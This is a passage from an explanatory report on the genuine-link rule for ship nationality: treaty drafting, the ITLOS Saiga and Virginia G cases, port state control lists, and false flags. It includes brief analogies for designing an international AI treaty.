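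Liberia could support this addition because governments disagreed about what it meant. Traditional maritime states saw effective control as an indispensable part of the genuine link, while open-registry states saw it as a separate duty. If a flag state never checks its ships, then under the first reading the link is missing and the ships' nationality may be open to challenge. Under the second, the state has broken the treaty but the ships keep their flag. The French text, which has the same authority as the English, leaves more room for disagreement because it requires a *lien substantiel*, or substantial link, and a link can be genuine without being substantial.

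The deletion is good evidence that governments did not want non-recognition to be the standard remedy for a missing link, but weaker evidence that they wanted no remedy at all. Fewer than half of the delegations in the final vote supported the deletion, and the article still uses the word "must". Churchill and Hedley concluded that a state with no genuine link to a ship cannot exercise diplomatic protection for it. This would treat the ship roughly as Nottebohm was treated, but the text of the convention does not include such a rule.

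### What changed in 1982

The negotiators of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which governments adopted in 1982, used Article 5 as their starting point. Article 91 repeats it almost word for word as far as the genuine link and then stops. The duty of effective control now opens a separate article, Article 94, which sets out the flag state's duties in much more detail. Some of these had already appeared elsewhere in the 1958 convention. Under Article 94 a flag state must, among other things:

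- keep a register of its ships and apply its own law to each ship, its master and its crew;
- take measures on construction, seaworthiness, manning, labour conditions and the prevention of collisions;
- make sure that a qualified surveyor examines each ship before registration and at suitable intervals afterwards;
- follow generally accepted international standards;
- hold an inquiry into serious accidents on the high seas that harm other states' nationals, ships or installations, or the marine environment.

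Article 94 also gives other states a limited way to respond to a negligent flag state. A government with clear grounds to believe that a ship is not under proper control may report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate and, "if appropriate", correct the problem. The article does not authorise the complaining government to refuse to recognise the ship's flag.

| Text | Tie between ship and state | Is recognition by other states tied to it? | Where is the duty of effective control? |
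|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's 1955 draft | Ownership tests | Yes | Not in the same article |
| Commission's 1956 draft | "Genuine link", undefined | Yes | Not in the same article |
| High Seas Convention, 1958 | "Genuine link", undefined | No | In the same article, after "in particular" |
| UNCLOS, 1982 | "Genuine link", undefined | No | In Article 94 |

Lawyers can draw opposite conclusions from the separation of the two articles. One is that bad supervision now has its own article and remedy, so it cannot cast doubt on a ship's nationality. The law-of-the-sea tribunal later favoured this view. The other is that, since Article 94 already deals with control, the genuine link in Article 91 ought to require something more, such as national owners or crew. Otherwise the genuine-link requirement would add nothing.

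Churchill and Hedley took a position between the two. They thought that registration alone could not make a link genuine, but that a state could choose how to establish one. The state might require the ship's owners or crew to be its nationals, or it might show at registration that it has enough qualified people to survey the ship and check the crew's certificates. A well-run open registry could meet this last standard even if foreigners owned all its ships. The United States has never joined UNCLOS, so its relevant treaty is still the 1958 convention, which deals with the genuine link and the state's control over its ships in the same sentence.

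### A ship is property

Part of the trouble comes from François's comparison of ships with persons. A ship is property. It has no family or sentiments and cannot choose to settle in a country, so most of the facts that counted in Nottebohm have no equivalent for a ship, as Churchill and Hedley pointed out. One could look at the owner's ties instead, but then the test measures the owner's nationality, and the owner may be a company owned by other companies.

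The two kinds of nationality also serve different purposes. A person's nationality gives him rights, such as a right to live in the country and the possibility of its protection abroad, while a ship's mainly determines which government has authority over it on the high seas. For this reason, the legal scholar H. Meyers wanted to replace "nationality" with "allocation". He compared a flag state's jurisdiction with a state's authority over its own territory. In both cases, a state may keep other states out, and in return it must protect their rights within the area it controls.

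On Meyers's approach, the owner's nationality matters much less than whether the flag state governs the ship. The French jurist Gilbert Gidel argued similarly at the 1958 conference that a state could choose its own criteria for granting ships its nationality, so long as the result was effective control. For the Greek family's bulk carrier, the question would be whether Liberia supervises the surveyors, investigates accidents and strikes failing ships off its register. The family's lack of any connection with Liberia might make those tasks harder, but it would not prove that Liberia was neglecting them.

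Treating a ship's nationality like a person's also leads to the wrong penalty. Nottebohm lost a benefit when the judges refused to let Liechtenstein act for him. But a ship whose flag nobody recognised would lose the one government with general authority over it on the high seas, and no other government would have to take its place. Drafters of an AI treaty could make the same mistake if they let other parties reject a pledge because the developer had no genuine link with the pledging state, but did not say which state would answer for the developer instead, leaving the developer covered by no pledge.

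## Why did the genuine-link rule not stop open registries?

International judges dealt with the genuine link three times between 1960 and 2014, and the state with the open registry won each time. Governments also tried to define the link in a separate treaty, but too few joined it. When the UN's shipping agency published advice on registering ships in 2026, it left out the phrase "genuine link".

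### A seat on the safety committee

The first dispute concerned an election in January 1959, at the first assembly of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, which later became the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Its treaty provided for a Maritime Safety Committee of fourteen states, at least eight of which had to be "the largest ship-owning nations". Liberia ranked third among the members by registered tonnage, and Panama eighth. But the Assembly voted on each country separately, and rejected Liberia by 14 votes to 11 and Panama by 14 to 9. The countries ranked ninth and tenth took their places.

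Britain's delegate had argued that the ships did not really belong to Liberia and Panama, and that neither country could contribute much to maritime safety. The American delegate replied that the two had 15% of the world's active fleet between them and should join automatically. At Liberia's request, the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. In *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960), the court decided by nine votes to five that the Assembly had broken the organisation's treaty.

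The judges considered whether "ship-owning" referred to the ships that a country's nationals owned or to the ships on the country's register. Norway had suggested measuring national ownership by taking the tonnage under a country's flag, subtracting what foreigners owned, and adding what its nationals owned under other flags. The judges chose the register, partly because the organisation already used it for other purposes, such as calculating members' fees. They also thought it would be hard to trace the nationality of every shareholder, and they could quote the British delegate, who had called that approach "unnecessarily complicated" while opposing Liberia's election.

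Some governments had argued that the Assembly could take the genuine link into account. The International Court of Justice had already settled on registered tonnage as the measure, so it called this argument irrelevant and did not examine it. The Court therefore did not define the link or approve of open registries. But its opinion meant that a foreign-owned ship counted as much toward Liberia's rank as a Liberian-owned one, so a state could gain influence as well as fees by attracting foreign owners. The Assembly chose a new committee in 1961.

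The judges also had a practical reason. The committee could only make recommendations, which would achieve little without the states that had authority over much of the world's fleet. An AI treaty might face the same difficulty. If it allocated votes by the amount of frontier AI work under each state's pledges, a state could gain votes by attracting developers, but excluding that state would make its developers harder to reach.

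### A treaty to define the link

In the 1970s many developing countries wanted to phase out open registries, hoping to build up fleets of their own. Long negotiations at UNCTAD ended in a compromise, the United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships, which governments adopted in February 1986. It has conditions of three kinds:

- **Ownership:** the flag state's law must provide for its nationals to share in owning its ships, to a degree that lets the state control them effectively.
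- **Manning:** a satisfactory part of the officers and crew must be nationals or permanent residents of the flag state.
- **Management:** the company that owns the ship must have its legal home or principal place of business in the flag state, or at least a representative there.

*A Unified Understanding of Ship Nationality in Peace and War* (Raina, 2022) points out that a state may choose between the ownership and manning conditions. The convention sets no minimum percentage for either. The Greek family in the earlier example would meet the management condition with the Liberian company it already has. Liberian law also treats that company as a national, so the family might meet the ownership condition without any Liberian investors.

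The convention needs 40 parties with at least a quarter of the world's tonnage to take effect. The IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* lists only 15 parties as of March 2020. Liberia is one of them, which suggests that the convention posed little threat to its business. Liberia also brings a great deal of tonnage, so the convention more obviously lacks states than tonnage.

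Most governments probably had too little to gain by joining. The conditions were too loose to satisfy opponents of open registries, and states with open registries could carry on without joining. Meanwhile, some traditional maritime states were copying part of the open-registry model. In 1987 Norway opened a second, international register, where owners could employ foreign crews at foreign wages.

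### The *Saiga*

The question of whether a particular ship had a genuine link to its flag state finally reached a court in the case of the *Saiga*, a small tanker that refuelled fishing boats off West Africa. Its owner was Cypriot, its manager Scottish and its crew Ukrainian, and it flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a Caribbean state with an open registry. In October 1997 it sold fuel to three boats in Guinea's exclusive economic zone, the area up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state controls fishing and other resources. Guinean patrol boats caught the tanker the next day and opened fire, and two people on board were injured. Guinea took the cargo and held the ship until February 1998.

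Saint Vincent sued at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which hears disputes under UNCLOS. Guinea replied that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality. Saint Vincent had no authority over the owner or the operator, and Guinea argued that it therefore could not control the ship and had no genuine link with it.

Saint Vincent's evidence of a link was fairly modest. According to *The M/V "Saiga" (No.2) (Saint Vincent and the Grenadines v. Guinea)* (2000), a note on the case, a company formed in Saint Vincent represented the owner there, and classification societies surveyed the ship at least once a year on Saint Vincent's behalf. The government also supervised the ship's compliance with safety and pollution treaties. Its law gave Vincentian sailors preference for jobs, though the ship's crew was Ukrainian.

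In July 1999 the tribunal rejected Guinea's objection. Article 91 of UNCLOS does not specify what happens when there is no link, so the judges relied on the drafting history, particularly the words about recognition that governments had deleted in 1958. They also found that Article 94(6), which lets a state report a badly controlled ship to its flag state, does not let the reporting state refuse to recognise the flag.

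The tribunal concluded that the genuine-link rule is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, not to give other states grounds for challenging a registration. It added that Guinea had not proved the link was missing, so Guinea would have lost this point even if a missing link had allowed it to ignore the flag. The tribunal also found the arrest unlawful and the force excessive, and awarded Saint Vincent about $2.1 million plus interest.

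Saint Vincent won even though the ship's provisional certificate had expired in September 1997 and the registry issued a permanent one only in November, after the arrest. Most of the judges still accepted Saint Vincent as the flag state, because it had always acted as one and Guinea had not raised the problem when it seized the ship's papers. Two judges dissented, mainly over the gap in registration. Thomas Mensah, the tribunal's president, thought the ship had not been Vincentian on the day of the arrest, but he did not want to leave the people involved without redress, as Nottebohm had been in 1955.

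### The *Virginia G*

Guinea-Bissau tried a more specific argument fifteen years later. In August 2009 it had arrested the *Virginia G*, a Panamanian-flag tanker, for refuelling foreign fishing vessels in its exclusive economic zone. It confiscated the ship and the fuel, and released the ship only in October 2010, according to a press release from ITLOS, the tribunal in Hamburg. When Panama brought a claim, Guinea-Bissau objected that neither the owner nor the crew came from Panama. It called a Panamanian owner and crew "essential conditions" of a genuine link, according to *The M/V "Virginia G" Case (Panama/Guinea-Bissau) (ITLOS)* (2014), an introduction to the judgment.

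In April 2014 the tribunal rejected this definition, which was much like the one some governments had wanted in the 1950s. It held that a state could grant a ship its nationality without the link already being in place. The tribunal took the link to mean that once a ship is registered, the flag state must exercise effective jurisdiction and control over it. This reversed the order in the 1956 draft by putting registration before the link. The tribunal found no reason to doubt that Panama had exercised such jurisdiction and control.

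According to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the tribunal held that the inspection and arrest were lawful, but that Guinea-Bissau had broken UNCLOS by confiscating the ship and failing to notify Panama. Nine judges voted against the finding on confiscation. The lawyers García-Gallardo and Mizzi (2015) noted that the ruling also helps shipowners by allowing Panama to claim on behalf of everyone with an interest in the ship, whatever their nationality. A foreign owner who pays for Panama's flag therefore also gets a government that can bring claims on the owner's behalf.

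### Did the tribunal read the rule correctly?

Raina objects that the tribunal's reading makes Article 91 add nothing to Article 94, and so breaks the basic principle of treaty interpretation that every term should have some effect. In Raina's view, a ship without a genuine link does not properly acquire the flag state's nationality.

Several judges also had doubts. In the *Saiga* case, David Anderson did not accept that the link was irrelevant to the grant of nationality, because the word "genuine" implies good faith. In the *Virginia G* case, Tafsir Ndiaye argued that a state could not control a ship effectively without control over its owners and operators. His argument is partly right. Liberia can strike a ship off its register without any power over the Greek family, but would find it much harder to make the family pay a fine. Raina also counts José Luis Jesus as a critic, but Jesus's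 statement that the grant of nationality comes before the duty to secure a link sounds closer to the tribunal's view.

*The M/V “Virginia G” Case (Panama/Guinea-Bissau) (ITLOS)* makes a more cautious criticism, that the tribunal could have required a flag state to establish a link with the people behind a ship when registering it, and a further link of effective control afterwards. Other states would still have had to recognise the flag. This reading would give Article 91 a purpose without leaving any ship stateless, but a state that registered ships without a link would face little more than complaints.

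Churchill and Hedley would at least bar such a state from exercising diplomatic protection for the ship. Guinea and Guinea-Bissau sought much the same thing when they tried to have the claims dismissed, but the tribunal's reasoning largely rules it out. However, the judges did not think the link was missing in either case, so they have not had to decide a claim by a state that had plainly never supervised the ship. Even if Churchill and Hedley are right, the penalty would matter little to most owners, because it has an effect only when another government has wronged the ship. It would also fall on the crew, who may have had no say in the choice of flag.

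Raina finds support in how governments treated Russian shipping after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Britain, the United States and Canada barred ships with Russian owners or operators, whatever flag they flew. The European Union barred ships that flew the Russian flag or had dropped it since 24 February. In wartime, navies have long considered more than a ship's flag when deciding whether it belongs to the enemy, and Raina argues that these governments were doing the same in peacetime.

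The bans are weak evidence about nationality, because a government can usually close its ports to a ship without denying that the ship is Liberian or Panamanian. But they cast doubt on the assumption in the 1960 opinion that ownership is too difficult to use as a test. Three governments wrote an ownership test into their rules within weeks, and left port operators to work out which ships were covered.

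### The IMO's advice in 2026

Governments took up ship registration again after a series of frauds in which companies posed as national registries or ships used flags without permission. The IMO's Legal Committee approved new guidelines in April 2026, and they were published in June. The *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026) are voluntary and add no obligations beyond existing treaties. They refer to each state's "sovereign right" to manage its own registry under Article 91, which contains the genuine-link rule, but do not use the phrase "genuine link".

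Most of the advice concerns paperwork. A registry should establish who owns a ship from documents such as company records, shareholder lists and passports. It should confirm the ship's identity from its IMO number, which stays with it for life, and get proof that the previous registry has removed it. It should also screen the owners, managers and lenders against sanctions lists. If a government hires a private firm to run its registry, the contract should define the firm's tasks and provide for official supervision.

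These checks could make it harder for owners to hide behind a chain of companies. The Liberian registry would ask the Greek family for company papers and perhaps passports, and would learn who really owned the bulk carrier. It could then register the ship as before, because the IMO guidelines don't require the owner to have any connection with Liberia.

The omission fits the IMO's general approach. The agency accepts the tribunal's view that the link exists to help enforce flag states' duties. Because so many ships now use open registries, it concentrates on getting the states that run them to supervise their ships properly. It has largely stopped trying to settle which ships a state may register.

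### Four possible causes

The rule had at least four weaknesses that might explain why open registries survived it:

1. No treaty in force defined the link.
2. No treaty attached a consequence to its absence.
3. The registering state was the judge of its own conduct.
4. Registered tonnage brought influence to the states that benefited from open registries.

The lack of a definition did not decide any of the three cases, although it is the rule's most obvious weakness. In 1960 the judges did not rule on what a genuine link was. Guinea-Bissau offered a clear definition and still lost. The 1986 convention set conditions, but they were loose, and governments did not bring them into force.

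The parties' conduct did not settle the meaning of "genuine link" either. Churchill and Hedley explained that later practice can clarify a vague treaty term only if the practice is consistent. Among the 53 parties to the 1958 convention that had merchant fleets, some set strict conditions on owners and crews, while others had open registers. A better definition might have helped a court that wanted to enforce the rule, but it would not by itself have given the court anything to enforce.

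The lack of a penalty explains much more. Under the tribunal's reasoning in the *Saiga* case, Guinea could not have ignored the flag even if it had proved that the link was missing. It could only have reported the problem to Saint Vincent. A penalty might also have eventually produced a definition, since courts would have had to decide which ships deserved it. But governments understandably left one out, because the obvious penalty was to stop recognising the flag, and this could have caused chaos with so many ships under open registries.

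The genuine-link rule is even less effective because flag states judge their own compliance. A flag state sets its own conditions for registration, and no international body has to approve an ordinary registration. The flag state also investigates complaints about its own ships and decides how much of the 2026 guidelines' advice to follow. This freedom has limits, since outside judges did examine the evidence about Saint Vincent and Panama. But they could do so only because a coastal state had arrested a ship and the flag state had chosen to sue.

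Tonnage clearly mattered in 1960, when it earned Liberia and Panama their places on the Maritime Safety Committee, but it explains later events less well. The committee is now open to every IMO member, and votes at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea are not weighted by tonnage. Open registries also could not have blocked the 1986 convention by themselves, since the other fleets had far more than the quarter of world tonnage it needed. Their size still matters indirectly. Many IMO treaties take effect only when states with a certain share of the world fleet have joined, so negotiators want the large registries' support.

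The genuine-link rule would probably have failed even without the tonnage advantage, because a state lost nothing by ignoring it and no outsider routinely checked compliance. Even with a vague definition, the rule might have worked if other states could have imposed a limited penalty after an independent decision that a state had broken it.

### Should other states respect the flag of an unwilling state?

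Cavalcanti de Mello Filho proposes a penalty that would not depend on defining the link. He argues that the debate has focused too much on whether small states can control foreign-owned ships. The Marshall Islands, for example, has few resources of its own but runs a respected registry, using competent surveyors, offices in major ports and the power to strike off bad ships. He would ask instead whether a flag state is willing to control its ships. Under his proposal, if a state deliberately shelters ships that break safety and pollution rules, other states should be able to stop recognising its exclusive jurisdiction over them.

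His main example is the dark fleet. In 2018 Gabon hired a private company in the United Arab Emirates to run its registry. By 2024 the registry was growing faster than any other by tonnage because of dark-fleet ships. The EU and Britain imposed sanctions on the company in July 2025, but it apparently carried on much as before. A court would struggle to show that Gabon was incapable of controlling those ships, but might more easily show that Gabon had ignored repeated warnings about them.

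This kind of non-recognition is narrower than the one Guinea wanted. The ship would keep its nationality and its place on the register. The flag state would lose only its right to keep other governments from exercising jurisdiction over the ship. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho thinks the tribunal confused the two in the *Saiga* case. He also doubts how it used the drafting history. El Salvador proposed the deletion in the full conference in 1958 because it was worried about interference with a state's sovereign right to grant nationality. No other delegation discussed the point there, so the deletion may have had nothing to do with ships that nobody controlled.

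His historical precedents fit the proposal less well. In 1826 Britain authorised its navy to seize armed Greek merchant ships because the Greek authorities, "however willing", could not stop their attacks. In 1854 France refused to recognise a Swiss maritime flag because landlocked Switzerland could neither control nor protect ships at sea. Both governments acted because the flag state could not control its ships, the test he wants to move away from. The examples do support his broader claim that a flag once depended on effective control, but both are much older than UNCLOS.

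The greater difficulty is who should judge a state's willingness. At present the flag state judges itself. Under this proposal, the government that wants to board the ship would judge first, and it might have political reasons for stopping that cargo. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho recommends caution, with formal reports under Article 94(6) and high-level diplomatic contact before any boarding. Some small governments may not know what their private registries are doing. The Cook Islands expected only NZ$66,000 a year from its registry, so it might well give up suspicious ships if another government asked.

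An AI treaty could include a similar penalty from the start. Its parties might agree to let the pledging state alone supervise each developer, provided it actually does so. If the state ignored documented warnings, the other parties could demand information from the developer or inspect its work themselves. The pledge would stay in force, but the developer could no longer use the pledging state to block oversight by the others. To avoid the problem with Cavalcanti de Mello Filho's proposal, an independent panel rather than a rival government would need to decide when a state had failed.

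## What restrains ships under open registries, if not the genuine link?

A merchant ship has to enter ports to earn money, and a government has authority over the ships in its ports whatever flags they fly. Under port state control, governments use that authority to inspect foreign ships and detain unsafe ones. This has probably done more than the genuine-link rule to keep open-registry ships up to standard, because an inspector in Rotterdam can detain a dangerous Greek-owned ship without considering why it flies Liberia's flag. But inspectors can do little about ships that never enter their ports, and many tankers carrying sanctioned oil now avoid strict ports.

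### The Paris and Tokyo agreements

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under Liberia's flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tons of oil. Some European governments had just agreed in The Hague to check working conditions on foreign ships, and the wreck brought pressure for wider inspections. In January 1982 fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement between maritime authorities that also covers safety and pollution, according to *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*, a summary from the international ports' association, IAPH. The Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* puts the current membership at 27, not counting Russia, which the other members have suspended.

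Asian and Pacific authorities signed a similar agreement, the Tokyo MOU, in December 1993. It now has 22 members, according to its *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. They include Panama, the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu, so some states with open registries also inspect other countries' ships. The Marshall Islands carried out only 12 inspections in 2025, while China carried out nearly 9,900. There are nine regional agreements in all, and the US Coast Guard runs its own programme.

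Members share their results, so a good ship isn't inspected in every port. Sharing the work also protects strict ports from losing business. If Rotterdam alone detained bad ships, their owners could send the cargo to Antwerp instead.

### From arrival to detention

Suppose the Greek family's bulk carrier is sailing to Rotterdam. A shared database gives the ship a risk profile based on its type and age, its flag, its classification society, the company that manages it and its own inspection record. Paris inspectors normally visit a low-risk ship every two to three years and a high-risk ship about every six months. Once the ship is overdue for inspection, it becomes "Priority I" and the port has to inspect it.

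The inspector checks the certificates and walks around the ship. If something looks wrong, such as a fire door that will not close, the inspector examines the ship in more detail. The inspector checks the ship against the safety, pollution and labour conventions and records each failing as a deficiency. The crew can often fix these before the ship sails. According to the Tokyo MOU, inspectors detain a ship when its condition or its crew falls substantially short of the conventions. They release it once it can sail without endangering people or posing an unreasonable threat to the sea. While the ship is detained, the owner pays for repairs and earns nothing from it.

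Detentions are fairly rare. The Paris MoU's annual report, *Port State Control* (2026), counts 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found deficiencies in 60% of inspections and detained the ship in 688 (4.18%). The detention rate has risen for two years and is well above its level just before the pandemic. Inspectors in the Tokyo region carried out a record 35,546 inspections and detained ships 1,255 times, a rate of 3.53%. The rate in the Black Sea was 6.78%, the highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. A high rate can mean worse ships or stricter inspectors, so the regional differences are hard to interpret.

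A ship that keeps failing inspections can lose access to every port in the Paris MoU region. Members ban ships for repeated detentions, for sailing despite a detention, and for not going to the repair yard inspectors named. A first ban for repeated detentions normally lasts at least three months. The Paris MoU recorded 45 bans from 2023 to 2025, 33 of them for repeated detentions. Panama-flagged ships received seven bans in 5,731 inspections, while Cameroon-flagged ships received six in 138.

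### No more favourable treatment

Port states have largely removed any advantage an owner might gain from choosing a flag state that has joined few shipping conventions. A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, but the Paris memorandum in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1996), provides for "no more favourable treatment" of ships whose flag state is not a party to a convention. Ship Inspection's *What is the “no more favourable treatment” rule?* gives the example of the international rules on air pollution from ships. Many states have not joined them, but their ships must still meet the rules to pass an inspection.

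The port state can do this without forcing the convention on the flag state, because it is setting a condition for using its own ports and the owner is free to trade elsewhere. The flag state still has no duty under the convention when the ship is on the high seas, though an owner who has fitted cleaner equipment for Rotterdam will probably keep it for the rest of the voyage.

Well-run registries support the clause. Dick Welsh, then director of the Isle of Man Ship Registry, called it "the absolute building block to safe shipping" in SuperyachtNews' *No more favourable treatment*. He thought flag states could otherwise get around conventions all over the world. The Bahamas registry's help page *What is the “no more favourable treatment” clause* (Lo Piccolo, 2022) gives a commercial reason. Without the clause, ships from countries that had joined a convention would have to compete with ships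 that avoided its costs.

The clause applies only where the port state has joined the convention in question. Mexico, for example, had not joined the Maritime Labour Convention by the end of 2025, according to the Tokyo MOU, so a ship can face checks under that convention in Australia but not in Mexico. An AI treaty could similarly apply its standards to every developer that sells in its members' markets, whichever state pledges for that developer.

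### White, grey and black lists

Port states also publish the record of each flag. The Paris authorities put every flag with at least 30 inspections over three years on a white, grey or black list. They start from an allowable detention rate of 7% and leave a margin for chance. For a flag with N inspections, the two limits are:

- white limit = 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07N × 0.93)
- black limit = 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07N × 0.93)

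The figure 1.645 gives a confidence level of 95%. A flag with fewer detentions than the white limit goes on the white list, one with more than the black limit goes on the black list, and the rest go on the grey list.

Panama had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025. Seven percent of that is 401.2, and the square-root term is 31.8, so the white limit is 401.2 − 0.5 − 31.8, or about 369. The black limit is about 433. Panama had 338 detentions, fewer than the white limit, so it moved to the white list on 1 July 2026. A year earlier it had 390 detentions in 5,854 inspections (Paris MoU, 2025), which was above the white limit of 377, so it was grey.

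A flag with as many inspections as Panama needs a detention rate of about 6.4% or less to make the Paris MoU white list. The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU “White List”* gives the standard as 7%, but Panama missed the list in the earlier period with a rate of 6.7%. Small flags need a much better record because chance affects their rates more. Morocco, for example, is on the grey list after a single detention in 43 inspections.

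| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | Paris list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Morocco | 43 | 1 | 2.3% | Grey |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 245 | 19 | 7.8% | Grey |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

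The white list is not very demanding for a large flag. The allowable rate of 7% is well above the actual average, so a flag can do worse than average and still make the list, as Liberia and Panama both did in 2025. But the gap between them and Cameroon is far too large for the formula to explain.

A ship can have a low-risk profile in the Paris region only if its flag is on the white list, and the Taipei Times (2025) reported that ships under white-listed flags in the Tokyo system need fewer inspections. A registry that wants to keep its good customers therefore has a commercial reason to stay white-listed by turning away substandard ships, even though each one would pay fees.

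Panama seems to have responded to this pressure. A week after it joined the grey list, *Panama pledges to purge more substandard ships from world's largest registry* reported that its registry had removed 216 ships. The Maritime Executive reports that Panama has more recently tightened its checks on new ships and tried to catch risky ones before they reach Paris MoU ports. In *Panama Returns to the Paris MoU White List*, the Panama Maritime Authority credits stronger management and compliance for the return.

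Panama regained its white status partly because the list covers three years, and the results for 2022 dropped out in 2026. Subtracting one set of published totals from the other gives Panama roughly 155 detentions in 2022, or 7.7% of inspections. Its detention rate was 5.2% in 2024 and 5.4% in 2025, so its ships had clearly improved since 2022 but did slightly worse in the last year before the upgrade.

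### Classification societies, insurers and audits

Inspectors also track the classification societies, which have a reason to be lenient because shipowners choose and pay them. To limit this leniency, the Paris MoU publishes how often inspectors detain a ship over a fault for which its society was responsible. From 2023 to 2025, there were 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections for DNV and 11 in 273 for the Bulgarian Register of Shipping. Using a society with a poor record worsens a ship's risk profile, so an owner who hires the cheapest one may lose more money to delays than he saves.

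Insurers have reason to avoid bad ships because they may have to pay for the accidents. A tanker carrying a large cargo of oil must also have a certificate of insurance against pollution, which inspectors can ask to see. The Tokyo MOU plans a special round of checks on these certificates. It is harder to tell how much insurers care about the flag itself. A column in The Maritime Executive says that white-list status makes a registry attractive to banks and insurers. Steamship Mutual's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2025 Published* (2026) shows that the insurer sends the lists to its members. Neither source shows that insurers charge higher premiums for ships under a black-listed flag.

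Since 2016 the IMO has required its member states to accept regular audits of how they carry out their duties under the main shipping treaties. For a low-risk profile, the Paris authorities require evidence that the flag state has been audited, but not that it did well. An audit may help a government that wants to improve, but the requirement does not keep out unwilling governments. The Paris MoU report lists Gabon among the audited states, although Gabon's register grew rapidly by accepting ships from the dark fleet.

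### Do the big open registries now perform well?

The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' association, gives the largest open registries good marks. In its 2025–2026 table, it rates flag states on 19 criteria, including inspection records and whether they have joined the main conventions. The five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one negative mark, according to MarineLink. The chamber's members use these flags, so it isn't a neutral judge. Its test is also fairly forgiving, since Panama did this well while it was on the Paris grey list.

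Port inspections are better evidence, and their results mostly match the chamber's assessment. All five flags are on the Paris white list and in the top group in the Tokyo MOU report, where Panama had 1,198 detentions in 26,416 inspections. These flags do well partly because of the ships they register. In the Paris region, inspectors detained 6.8% of the general cargo ships they examined in 2025, but 2.0% of container ships and 1.4% of gas carriers. A registry full of new gas carriers will therefore look better than one full of old coasters, even if both supervise their ships equally well.

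Still, a registry can have a good safety record without any national tie to its ships' owners or crews. Opponents of open registries in the 1950s feared that foreign ownership would make effective control impossible. The Marshall Islands' record is strong evidence against that fear, at least for ships that visit well-policed ports.

Port states can also abuse their powers. After Panama's Supreme Court cancelled a Hong Kong company's contract to run two canal ports in January 2026, Chinese authorities sharply increased detentions of Panamanian-flag ships. Detentions fell again after talks in Beijing, according to a column in The Maritime Executive. The timing suggests that the detentions were at least partly a punishment. The column also links them to Panama's loss of white-list status under the Paris memorandum, but this cannot be right, because China is not a member of the memorandum and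 Panama was already on its grey list.

### Wages and abandoned crews

The ITF, the seafarers' union federation, has long argued that safety is only part of the issue, because owners use flags of convenience mainly to avoid paying the wages they would owe at home. Port inspectors can check that sailors have contracts and that owners pay what the contracts require, but no binding convention sets an international minimum wage for them to enforce.

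Between September and November 2024, Paris MoU inspectors ran a campaign on wages and employment agreements. They detained 30 of 3,863 ships over these matters, or 0.78%, and the Paris MoU concluded that compliance was good. The ITF could accept that result without changing its mind, because an owner can pay a low wage in full and on time. *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non compliance*, from the campaigning charity Human Rights at Sea, complained that little had changed over the decades while billionaires grew richer at ordinary people's expense.

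Abandonment is a more serious problem. An owner who runs out of money may stop paying the crew and leave them on board, sometimes without food, fuel or a ticket home. MarineLink's *IMO Approves New Guidelines on Ship Registration* reported 410 new cases in 2025, far more than in any earlier year, affecting more than 6,000 seafarers. There were another 103 by mid-April 2026. In 185 of the 2025 cases, the crew had no financial guarantee, although the Maritime Labour Convention requires one.

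These totals do not separate open registries from other flags, so they do not by themselves show that open registries are to blame. But the common form of ownership makes abandonment easier. If the Greek family's bulk carrier ran up debts greater than its value, the Liberian company that owns it would have nothing else to pay them with, and the family could abandon the ship without paying the debts itself. A detention could even lead to abandonment if the repairs cost more than the ship was worth. The ITF therefore has a stronger case about the ship's owners than about its safety condition.

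### Ships that stay away from strict ports

Port state control works only on ships that come into port. The Paris MoU warns that some possibly substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping. Many of these belong to the dark fleet. A tanker can load oil in a country under sanctions, sail past Europe and deliver to a buyer in Asia, perhaps transferring the cargo to another ship on the way. Its owner has little reason to care how the Paris MoU rates the ship's flag.

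Sanctions have pushed many such ships off the respectable registers, and some now use false flags. Unlike a ship under a flag of convenience, a ship under a false flag is not on the register of the state whose flag it flies, and it may carry forged certificates from a website that poses as a national registry. *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that the ship-tracking company Windward identified 22 fraudulent registries and estimated that about 430 tankers were carrying Iranian oil in 2026, 62% of them under false flags. Windward sells this kind of analysis, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

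The IMO's figures also show that the problem is growing. The Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised it there in 2017, reporting about 73 ships using its flag without permission, according to IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*. The IMO now marks a ship as falsely flagged in its database once the government concerned confirms that the ship is not on its register. There were 470 such ships at the end of 2025, 550 three months later, and 587 in November 2026, according to PortNews. The IMO's Legal Committee gave a figure of 529 in April, but this isn't comparable with the 587 because it counted ships that had flown a false flag at some time in the previous year. Some of the increase may come from governments reporting more cases.

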